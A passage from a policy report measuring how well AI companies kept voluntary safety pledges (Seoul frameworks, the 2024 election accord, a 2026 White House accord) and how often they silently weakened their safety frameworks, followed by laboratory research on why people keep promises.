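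The text changed once between the rounds. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and in September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company like Adobe could have signed and never released a model that the promise covered. The change, made within seven weeks, looks like a repair to hurried drafting, though the White House may have been adapting a sound text to weaker developers.

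### The Seoul deadline

In Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. This pledge is easier to score because it called for one document by one date, and a company could not have kept it without the public being able to see.

The table covers the original 16 signatories. The last row lists those missing from METR's December 2025 survey of published frameworks.

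| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before they signed | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025, just before the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Late | xAI (draft in February 2025, framework in August 2025) |
| None in METR's survey | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

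How well the pledge did depends on what counts as keeping it:

- Nine of the 16 companies, or 56 per cent, published a finished framework on time.
- Three of those nine already had one when they signed. Of the 13 companies that had to produce something new, six did so on time, or 46 per cent.
- Only six of the 16, or 38 per cent, publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, according to The Midas Project (2025), which graded the companies just after the deadline.

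The second figure is the most useful for predicting what a pledge will make companies do, because it excludes companies that had already done what they pledged. The third depends on a watchdog's reading of the text, and other readers might be more generous.

The frameworks that existed at the deadline varied a lot. The Midas Project gave Anthropic its highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. It found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and models that deceive their developers. Meta had published a framework by the deadline but, in the group's view, still failed to meet every part of the promise.

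xAI had only a draft. It was eight pages long, was meant for future models that the company wasn't yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without one. A draft like this is a cheap way to avoid looking absent on the day. It committed xAI to very little about Grok, the model people were actually using, and it replaced a deadline that governments had set with one that xAI had set for itself. xAI missed that too.

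The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Five of the nine that were on time published in the last days before the summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They didn't necessarily write the frameworks in a hurry, though. They had nearly nine months, and some may have finished earlier and waited to publish.

The six companies in the last row seem to have faced no particular consequences. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework at Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Zhang and colleagues note that since 1 January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company covered by that law can no longer withdraw its framework just because it has lost interest in its Seoul pledge.

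### The 2024 election accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms promised to limit the harm that deceptive AI content could do to elections. Many countries were holding elections that year, so the signers couldn't delay the work for long. Their eight commitments included building tools to identify AI-generated content, assessing their models for election risks, responding to deceptive content on their platforms, and telling the public what they were doing.

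The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, praised the accord when it was signed. A year later, its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed how the companies had done. The review drew on three opportunities for companies to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website in September, and the Center's own request in December. The Center rated each company's commitments as met, partly met, or not reported, using the company's best answer from the three occasions without checking whether it was true.

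Even on those generous terms, the record was patchy. About 85 per cent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, the companies that replied addressed 66 per cent of the commitments on average. Only six companies replied every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

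Many replies gave little detail. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe what they did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence of working with others, without saying what it had contributed. Google was much more specific, listing its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

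The response rate may have fallen because companies lost interest once the American election was over, or because the letters came from different senders. Warner, who wrote in May, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and a company has more reason to answer a senator than a policy institute like the Brennan Center, which wrote in December. If the Brennan Center had written first and Warner second, the response rate might have risen.

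Failing to reply is stronger evidence against a company here than in the White House study, because openness was one of the promises. A company that ignored all three requests would struggle to argue that it had kept that promise. The two averages, 66 and 52 per cent, can't be compared, because the Brennan Center's figure is the share of commitments that companies mentioned in their replies, while the White House study's is the share of indicators for which researchers found evidence.

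No one can judge the accord by how the elections went, either. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election, but that could be because the companies kept their promises or because the danger was smaller than people had feared.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses a panel to grade companies. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, one of which covers safety frameworks. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged those grades within each area and then across all six.

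The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Unlike a count of yes-or-no answers, this lets an expert treat the loss of a pause commitment as more serious than the lack of a bug bounty. But nobody can recalculate the result, especially as the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Like the other scorers, the institute has to assume that what companies publish is true.

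Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades reflect the experts' own idea of good practice rather than whether companies kept their promises, so a company that had promised nothing could still fail.

The index's one finding about durability is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger thresholds. Some of them now make pausing depend on what competitors do. The panel called this moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

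These four companies also have the highest grades. That makes some sense, because a company can't weaken a serious pledge it never made. Counting retreats from pause pledges would therefore make Mistral, which never published a framework, look more reliable than Anthropic.

Rushed drafting is a poor explanation for these retreats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had frameworks before the Seoul pledge set a deadline, and Meta had nearly nine months to write one. If all four still weakened their pause pledges, having time to draft them wasn't enough to protect them. More time may have helped with other promises, and there is no similar group of pause pledges written in a week to use as a comparison.

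Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and several of its experts share its fears. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. Both objections are reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by reading the old and new documents.

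### The September 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a clear case of a hurried pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the chief executives met President Trump for lunch on 29 September. The whole process took little more than a week and produced a one-page document.

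Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Huang. The document's own heading is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four steps:

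1. Put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
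3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this and receiving reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord sets no penalties, but it says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start".

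The new accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect: it has people both inside and outside the company check whether the company keeps its commitments. Wang and colleagues thought the lack of any required check was the main flaw in the 2023 commitments. But the new checkers report to the company's own board, and none of the accord's four steps requires the company to publish their findings. Someone scoring the accord in 2028 might therefore know how many auditors there were but not what they found.

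The accord also asks for less new action than it might seem to. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, already had a board committee overseeing its safety framework. A kept promise in such a case tells us little about what the accord achieved, as with the three companies that arrived in Seoul with frameworks already written.

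Two guests at the lunch, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, did not sign. This makes the six signatures slightly more informative, because it shows that a company could attend without signing. Microsoft and Amazon may still have intended to do what the accord asks, but disliked the wording or wanted their lawyers to have more than a week to review it.

Critics mostly objected to the lack of outside enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan saw the accord more favourably, as an attempt to balance regulation with room to innovate.

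### The due dates, and what is still pending

The government has added some supervision since September. Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

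On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. The table shows the position two days later.

| Step | Due | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the accord | None | Done on 29 September |
| Set up a government task force | None | Done in October |
| Agree on due dates | None | Done on 3 December |
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Pending |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Pending |
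| Announce a process for internal controls, with roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | 31 December 2026 | Pending |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Pending |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (an aim) | Pending |
| Finish the first audit | No date | Pending |
| Put the controls fully into operation | No date | Pending |

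By then, the companies had together only signed commitments and scheduled work. The roadmaps are the most interesting of the December items because the companies must also publish how their controls will stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Outsiders could compare the six roadmaps in January, as they compared the frameworks after Paris.

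The text still has gaps. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", which nobody has defined. A company could build its roadmap around areas where it already does well. Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. At the end of 2024, the Forum's members included Microsoft and Amazon, which haven't signed the accord, but not xAI or Nvidia, which have. Unless its membership has changed, two of the six signatories will be dealing with the government through an organization they don't belong to.

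The signatories have a mixed record of meeting earlier deadlines. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had a framework by the Seoul deadline. xAI was six months late, and Nvidia wasn't among the original 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

A second pledge from the same month may eventually allow a better test of whether haste affects how well companies keep their pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them, and the negotiations took two months, compared with about a week for the September accord. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed both, so a researcher could compare how well the same four companies keep each one.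 Microsoft signed only the Dumfries House Principles. It will be hard to decide what counts as breaking a promise to take "a human-centred approach" to AI.

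## What comparing document versions shows

Measuring whether commitments last, rather than whether developers comply with them, requires comparing the old and new texts sentence by sentence. Zhu did this in September 2026 for every developer that had revised its safety framework, including revisions that no journalist covered.

### How the tracing works

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its changes. Seven of the developers had at least two versions to compare. The study traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. About a quarter of them appear only in the later version of a pair.

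A commitment here is any sentence in which the company undertakes to do something, however weakly. Zhu ranks the wording by strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice, such as "we test every model", rank highest, followed by "aim to" and "expect to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A change to a lower level counts as material.

The coder looks for each old commitment in the new version and records whether the company retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. For each material change, the coder then reads the company's own changelog or announcement and picks one of three labels:

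- announced: the account identified the change and its direction
- partly announced: the company named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it
- silent: the company didn't mention even the group

The two silent revision rates differ only in how they treat the middle label:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

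xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so neither rate exists for xAI.

### One pair by hand

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) just before the Paris summit and replaced it a year later with the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Both versions are short enough to compare directly. The table applies Zhu's rules to six of the terms.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | Direction |
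|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the in-depth tests on a model | At least every six months | Only after material changes to the model's risk profile | Weaker |
| Use of test results in rating a model's risk | They "then inform" the rating | They "may also inform" it | Weaker |
| Review of the framework itself | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Weaker |
| Screening tests | During and after pre-training, and before release | The same, plus after post-training | Stronger |
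| Dangerous abilities tracked | Three | Five, with loss of control and harmful manipulation added | New |
| A risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce | Pause development and deployment | The same | Kept |

The third row is one of Zhu's examples of a partly announced change. Microsoft's changelog described it as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the timing had changed, but not that Microsoft now had to hold the reviews only half as often.

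Zhu compared the two versions in full and found 21 material changes: 9 weakenings, 4 strengthenings and 8 new commitments. Microsoft announced 3 of them, partly announced 5 and did not announce 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 86 per cent (18 of 21). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 62 per cent (13 of 21). Both rates are the highest in the study. Microsoft's announcement consisted of six items totalling 291 words.

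### What the revisions did

Across the eight pairs with a published account, 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent on the strict count and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient count. The counts differ by 134 changes, for which the company pointed to roughly the right part of the document but left readers to find the change. For instance, Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold as AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It later deleted the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

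Companies weakened existing commitments far more often than they strengthened them. Of the 306 material changes, 230 (75 per cent) were weakenings, including removals and relocations. In an average revision, companies weakened about 43 of every 100 commitments and left about the same number alone.

The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as gains, weakenings make up 48 per cent of all material changes. The 75 per cent figure is the right one for judging durability, because a new promise doesn't preserve an old one. But a framework that loses ten promises and gains fifteen isn't obviously worse. The reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the updated frameworks as fuller but said they had "weak teeth", which roughly fits these counts.

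Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict count, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), against 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). By that count, someone who relied on the companies' own accounts would have learned of only 57 of the weakenings. On the lenient count the figures are nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies mentioned the relevant part of the document about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear that a promise had become weaker than that it had become stronger. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on what they added.

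Meta disclosed at least one of its own changes in its changelog, which recorded that its response to a model with "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

OpenAI's April 2025 revision is a less encouraging example. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said it brought "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, but Zhu coded 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments as weakenings. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The new version kept only a discretionary clause about outside testing, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. Both descriptions could be fair, since OpenAI also added ten commitments and may have been thinking mainly of those. But long before Zhu's study, a human reader, thezvi, had noticed the gaps in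 the changelog and warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* against relying on it because "It is incomplete."

Perhaps the most important silent change concerns Anthropic's pause commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy to approve temporary measures. Those measures still had to give the same level of assurance as the proper ones. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. A promise to pause training if security fell short survived until February 2026, when Anthropic publicly dropped what remained of the pause commitment.

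### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model assisted with the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 found one error. Three fresh runs of the model disagreed with at least one of Zhu's codes on 249 commitments, so Zhu reviewed them all, had new copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements alone.

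Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

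The lenient rate is the least solid of the headline figures. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that most changes are weakenings is more solid. Zhu counts a change in both directions as a weakening, which raises the share, but it is still 70 per cent without those mixed cases. The strict rate also depends on what counts as one change. It falls to 49 per cent if each section of a framework counts once and mentioning any change in a section is enough.

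All the models came from Anthropic, whose own frameworks are in the sample. In the results, Anthropic weakened 103 of the 117 existing commitments it materially changed, so there is no obvious favouritism. A more likely problem is that related models misread the same sentence in the same way, and agreement between them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, also compared versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks. Their 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reports similar weakenings, including the deleted "2x". But Zhu used some of their examples to calibrate the coding, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

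### Frameworks from before the Seoul pledge and for its deadline

The published counts allow a rough comparison of how well frameworks written for a deadline last and how well others do, though Zhu doesn't address this question. The figures here are this report's own calculations from those counts.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before companies signed the Seoul pledge on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* confirms that OpenAI's dates from December 2023, and OpenAI (2025) still referred to that document in its update for the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and xAI first published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened.

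| Company | First version | Existing commitments traced | Weakened | Strengthened | Weakened, as share of changes | Weakened, per 100 traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 142 | 103 | 14 | 88% | 73 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 94% | 73 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 72 | 23 | 17 | 58% | 32 |
| All three from before Seoul | | 255 | 156 | 33 | 83% | 61 |
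| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 46% | 22 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 23 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 175 | 43 | 23 | 65% | 25 |
| All three for the deadline | | 264 | 63 | 40 | 61% | 24 |

(A commitment counts once for each revision it went through, which is why xAI's total is so large.)

On these figures, the earlier group weakened about two and a half times as many commitments per 100 traced as the companies that wrote for the deadline.

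Google DeepMind could belong to either group. It published its first version only four days before the Seoul pledge, and Zhu's tracing starts from its second, which came out on 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Moving it to the deadline group widens the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI, left in the other group, weakened 133 of the 149 commitments they changed (89 per cent), or 73 per 100 traced, while the enlarged deadline group weakened 86 of 143 (60 per cent), or 26 per 100 traced.

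The table leaves out Naver because the company published its first version in June 2024, after the pledge but well before the deadline, and because the only public English text of that version is a summary page. Adding Naver to the original deadline group would raise that group's rate only from 24 to 26 per 100.

### Other explanations for the gap

None of this shows that hurry helps. The companies had almost nine months to write the deadline frameworks, which is milder pressure than a weekend of negotiation with the Pentagon.

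Each group also has only three companies. The three earlier companies have the three highest rates per 100, but that would happen one time in 20 even if the date of the first version made no difference, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. Most of the gap between the groups comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's 32 is much closer to xAI's 25 than to Anthropic's 73.

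Some of the difference comes from which revisions are in the sample. Zhu left several small Anthropic updates out of the main count because the company had marked every edit in them. Zhu traced one of these separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it weakened only 4 of 61 commitments. Adding that update lowers the earlier group's rate from 61 to 51 per 100. The main count does include xAI's small revisions, such as one made ten days after the first draft that weakened 1 of 42 commitments.

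The versions also lasted for different lengths of time. OpenAI's first version was in force for sixteen months before the company replaced it, while xAI never kept a version unchanged for much more than six. The longer a version is in force, the more time a company has to change its mind about it. A hazard rate adjusts for this by counting weakened commitments per commitment-year. One commitment in force for two years counts as two commitment-years, as do two commitments in force for one year each. The earlier group weakened 156 commitments over about 230 commitment-years, or 68 per 100 commitment-years. The deadline group weakened 63 over about 158, or 40 per 100. The earlier group's rate is still 1.7 times the deadline group's, but the gap is much smaller than before the adjustment. Including Anthropic's small update barely changes the ratio.

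The first companies to publish also had no earlier policies to copy. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy before any company had tried to operate under such a document, and OpenAI called its first version a "Beta". By February 2025, later companies could read seventeen months of others' attempts and leave out whatever looked likely to cause trouble. If that is why their texts needed less weakening, the difference comes from publishing later and doesn't show what effect the deadline had.

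One pattern in the table does look like companies fixing rushed drafting, which should make some rules stricter. The deadline group strengthened 39 per cent of the commitments it changed, against 17 per cent for the earlier group, and Meta's 2026 revision added 57 new commitments. But new laws could have produced the same pattern. Microsoft now runs its screening tests on any model covered by the relevant European, Californian and New York laws. The first version of its commitments relied mainly on the company's own view of which models were at the frontier.

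### Do firmer promises have more to lose?

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more, so they had more to weaken or delete. A company that wrote "will" can change it to "aim to", then to "may", and then delete the sentence, and a company that published a number can remove it. A policy that began with "may" and gave no numbers leaves much less to weaken.

SaferAI's scores are one way to test this. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, with firm commitments scoring higher than discretionary ones. The median total was 18 per cent, with Cohere lowest at 8 and Anthropic highest at 34. The grades are low partly because the standard is high, but higher scores were already possible, since a company that copied the best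 existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54.

The three companies that published before the Seoul summit scored 34 (Anthropic), 33 (OpenAI) and 20 (Google DeepMind). Meta scored 21, Microsoft 18 and xAI 16. Google DeepMind is the most useful case for separating the effect of early publication from that of strong promises, because it published early but scored low. Its rate of weakening resembles Meta's rather than Anthropic's, as we would expect if the strength of the promises, and not early publication, were the cause.

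However, a score can help to explain only the revisions that came after it. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's second version, so OpenAI's 33 can't explain what the company had weakened in the first. For five of the six companies, Zhu traced a revision that started from the version SaferAI had scored:

| Version scored | SaferAI score | Commitments weakened in the next revision |
|---|---|---|
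| Anthropic 2.2 | 34% | 56 of 69 |
| Meta 1.1 | 21% | 11 of 49 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 20% | 6 of 39 |
| Microsoft 1 | 18% | 9 of 40 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 16% | 1 of 43 |

The highest scorer weakened the most and the lowest scorer the least. This gives the explanation some support but falls well short of proving it. The pattern depends almost entirely on Anthropic, since the other four scores are within five points of each other. xAI weakened 24 of 48 commitments two revisions later. Naver scored only 10 per cent and weakened 11 of 17, although its summary page makes that count unreliable. Frameworks also earn points for breadth, such as having a risk officer, as well as for firm wording. A better test would compare firm and vague sentences within the same framework, which is possible with the coding sheet Zhu has released.

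Individual cases suggest that companies are most likely to drop precise limits when a model is about to cross them. xAI's draft of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final version without them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version set a limit on lying in the MASK test, which Grok 4.1 Thinking barely met. In June 2026 xAI replaced that limit with general language about whether risks are "acceptable".

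Meta made a smaller edit of the same kind within eight weeks of publishing its framework. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equaled the best. It put the new file online under the old version number.

Microsoft's promise to pause, by contrast, did not change in its first revision. It applies when the company identifies a risk that "we cannot sufficiently mitigate", and Microsoft decides what is sufficient. An outsider would struggle to show that the promise had applied, let alone that Microsoft had broken it, so the company gives up very little by leaving it in place.

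Precise commitments can last when they are practical to follow, as Anthropic's detailed ASL-3 rules mostly have. A vague promise can last even if the company couldn't follow a precise version of it, so some of the deadline frameworks' apparent durability probably comes from how little they required of the companies that wrote them.

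## Experiments and records from outside AI

Nobody can give some AI companies a weekend to write their pledges and others six months, then compare how long the pledges last. Economists can run similar experiments with students, and governments have varied time pressure by accident in drug reviews, peace talks and laws. Some of these records go back far enough to show how the decisions turned out. But the best-controlled studies tend to be the least like an AI pledge, and several of the best known don't measure hurry.

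### Why people keep promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in California play a game in anonymous pairs. Player A can choose a safe option that pays each player $5 ($7 in some sessions), or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that pays A $12 unless it comes up 1. Rolling costs B $4. If A gets nothing, A never learns whether B kept the $14 or the die came up 1, so A can't catch B breaking a promise.

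In some sessions, B could send A a written message first. Selfish players would ignore such messages, because they don't affect the payoffs. But 52 of the 91 Bs who could write to A chose to roll (57 per cent), compared with 32 of the 93 who couldn't (34 per cent). Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't.

Promising probably changed what people did. If the gap between 79 and 33 existed only because considerate people make more promises, allowing messages would have sorted the Bs into two groups without raising the total number who rolled, but the total rose a lot. The Bs who made no promise also behaved almost exactly like the Bs who could not make one.

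Promise-keeping also doesn't seem to depend on who is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under double-blind conditions, meant to keep participants from worrying about what an observer might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. *Promises on the go* reports an experiment in a German university cafeteria in which students were given €4. Of those who had promised to pay back at least half, 63 per cent did so, although there was no foreseeable penalty for breaking the promise. In a group that simply chose whether to return money, 22 per cent returned any.

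Charness and Dufwenberg explain their result by guilt. Suppose B believes that A puts the chance of a roll at τ. A then expects to receive 10τ dollars on average, and a B who keeps the $14 feels guilty in proportion to that sum, at a rate γ that differs from person to person. B rolls if

14 − γ × 10τ < 10

If B's γ is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, keeping the money is worth 14 − 3 = $11 to B, more than the $10 from rolling. If a promise raises τ to 0.8, keeping the money is worth only 14 − 4.8 = $9.20, so B rolls. On this account, a promise works by raising the audience's expectations, so a pledge that nobody believes gives the company that made it little reason to keep it.

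In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested this against a simpler explanation, that people dislike breaking their word. In the experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if they were chosen to decide. The computer then picked one student in each pair as the decider and gave half the deciders a new partner, whose earlier conversation they could read. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so they had the same reason to expect a roll either way.

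Deciders who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner rolled, as promised, 73 per cent of the time. Those who had made a promise but now faced a partner with a promise from somebody else rolled only 54 per cent of the time, about the same as deciders who had promised nothing and kept their partner (52 per cent). If only the partner's expectations mattered, deciders should have honoured a stranger's promise as often as their own.

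A chief executive who inherits a safety pledge is in much the same position as the students whose partners were switched. The public still expects the company to keep the pledge, but the person deciding never made it. Vanberg's result suggests that a change of chief executive could weaken a pledge even if nothing else changed. A company can also drop a pledge without a change of leadership. Sundar Pichai published Google's weapons pledge in 2018 and was still running the company when it dropped the pledge in 2025.

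A later experiment comes closer to the way companies sign things at summits. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could no longer write their own messages and could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. These promises worked much less well than free-form messages, and people behaved much as they did when they couldn't communicate at all. If the same held for companies, a signature on somebody else's one-page text would be less reliable than a commitment in the company's own words. But a ready-made message also lacks other things, such as jokes, reasons and any sign of a human being at the other end, so we can't tell whether having to think about the wording made the difference.

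Applying any of this to companies raises a more basic problem. The students gave up $4 and were accountable to no one else. An executive who delays a product may give up millions of dollars that belong to other people, and may feel guiltier toward shareholders and staff than toward the public. A committee can also break a promise without any one member feeling responsible.

### Whether promises fade

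In laboratory experiments, people normally keep or break a promise within minutes of making it. *Trust and Promises over Time*, by Ederer and Schneider, tested longer delays with 707 students in Zurich and at Yale. It used the same game with higher stakes, so B gave up $12 by rolling. Some Bs decided before they left the laboratory, some within the next day, and some three weeks later. Each B made ten choices, and the computer picked one at random to count.

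B players who could send messages rolled in about 5.6 of their ten choices, compared with 3.7 for those who couldn't. After adjusting for differences between the students, those who could send messages rolled 1.80 more times when decisions were immediate, 1.91 more when they came the next day, and 1.77 more when they came three weeks later. Ederer and Schneider conclude that promises remain effective over time.

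Promises clearly still had some effect after three weeks. It is harder to say whether the effect had shrunk, because the standard error on the change is 0.87 choices, about half the whole effect. It could have shrunk by a third without an experiment of this size detecting it.

The students also passed up an obvious loophole. A student playing B who had written "I will choose ROLL" could have rolled in three of the ten choices and argued that this was, strictly, choosing to roll. Promisers were no more likely than other players to mix their choices this way, and if anything less likely, though they had neither months to look for loopholes nor lawyers to help them. Forgetting doesn't explain broken promises either. When the experimenters asked students to write out their messages again, 92 per cent of the new versions matched the originals on whether they contained a promise.

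However, nothing happened during the three weeks to make the promise harder for these students to keep. It cost the same $12 on the twenty-first day as on the first, whereas an AI pledge can suddenly become much harder to keep when a launch is at stake.

People are much worse at keeping some promises outside the laboratory. Ederer and Schneider cite a study of pledges to donate blood, on which almost everybody reneged, and one of a telephone appeal for the Danish Refugee Council, in which people who chose to pledge money for later were less likely to follow through than those who gave during the call. Saying "later" is a polite way to end a phone call, and the promise has served that purpose once the call is over. A chief executive's promise at a summit may likewise have served its purpose once the summit is over, and xAI's draft framework for the Paris summit looks a lot like such a promise.

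All of these experiments test what happens after someone makes a promise. None of them compares hurried promises with promises people had time to consider, so none can show that hurried promises are less likely to last.

### What deadlines do to bargaining

Experiments on bargaining vary the time available, and their best-known result is that people tend to settle at the last moment. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found in 1988 that, in the laboratory, this tendency varied much less with changes in the set-up than other features of the agreements did. The same pattern appears in one sample of American civil cases, where 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

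An agreement signed at the last minute wasn't necessarily rushed, because each side may have known for weeks what it would accept and waited in the hope that the other would give way first. A researcher who measured hurry by how close the signing came to the deadline would therefore count many ordinary negotiations as rushed, and should look for the date of the first draft instead.

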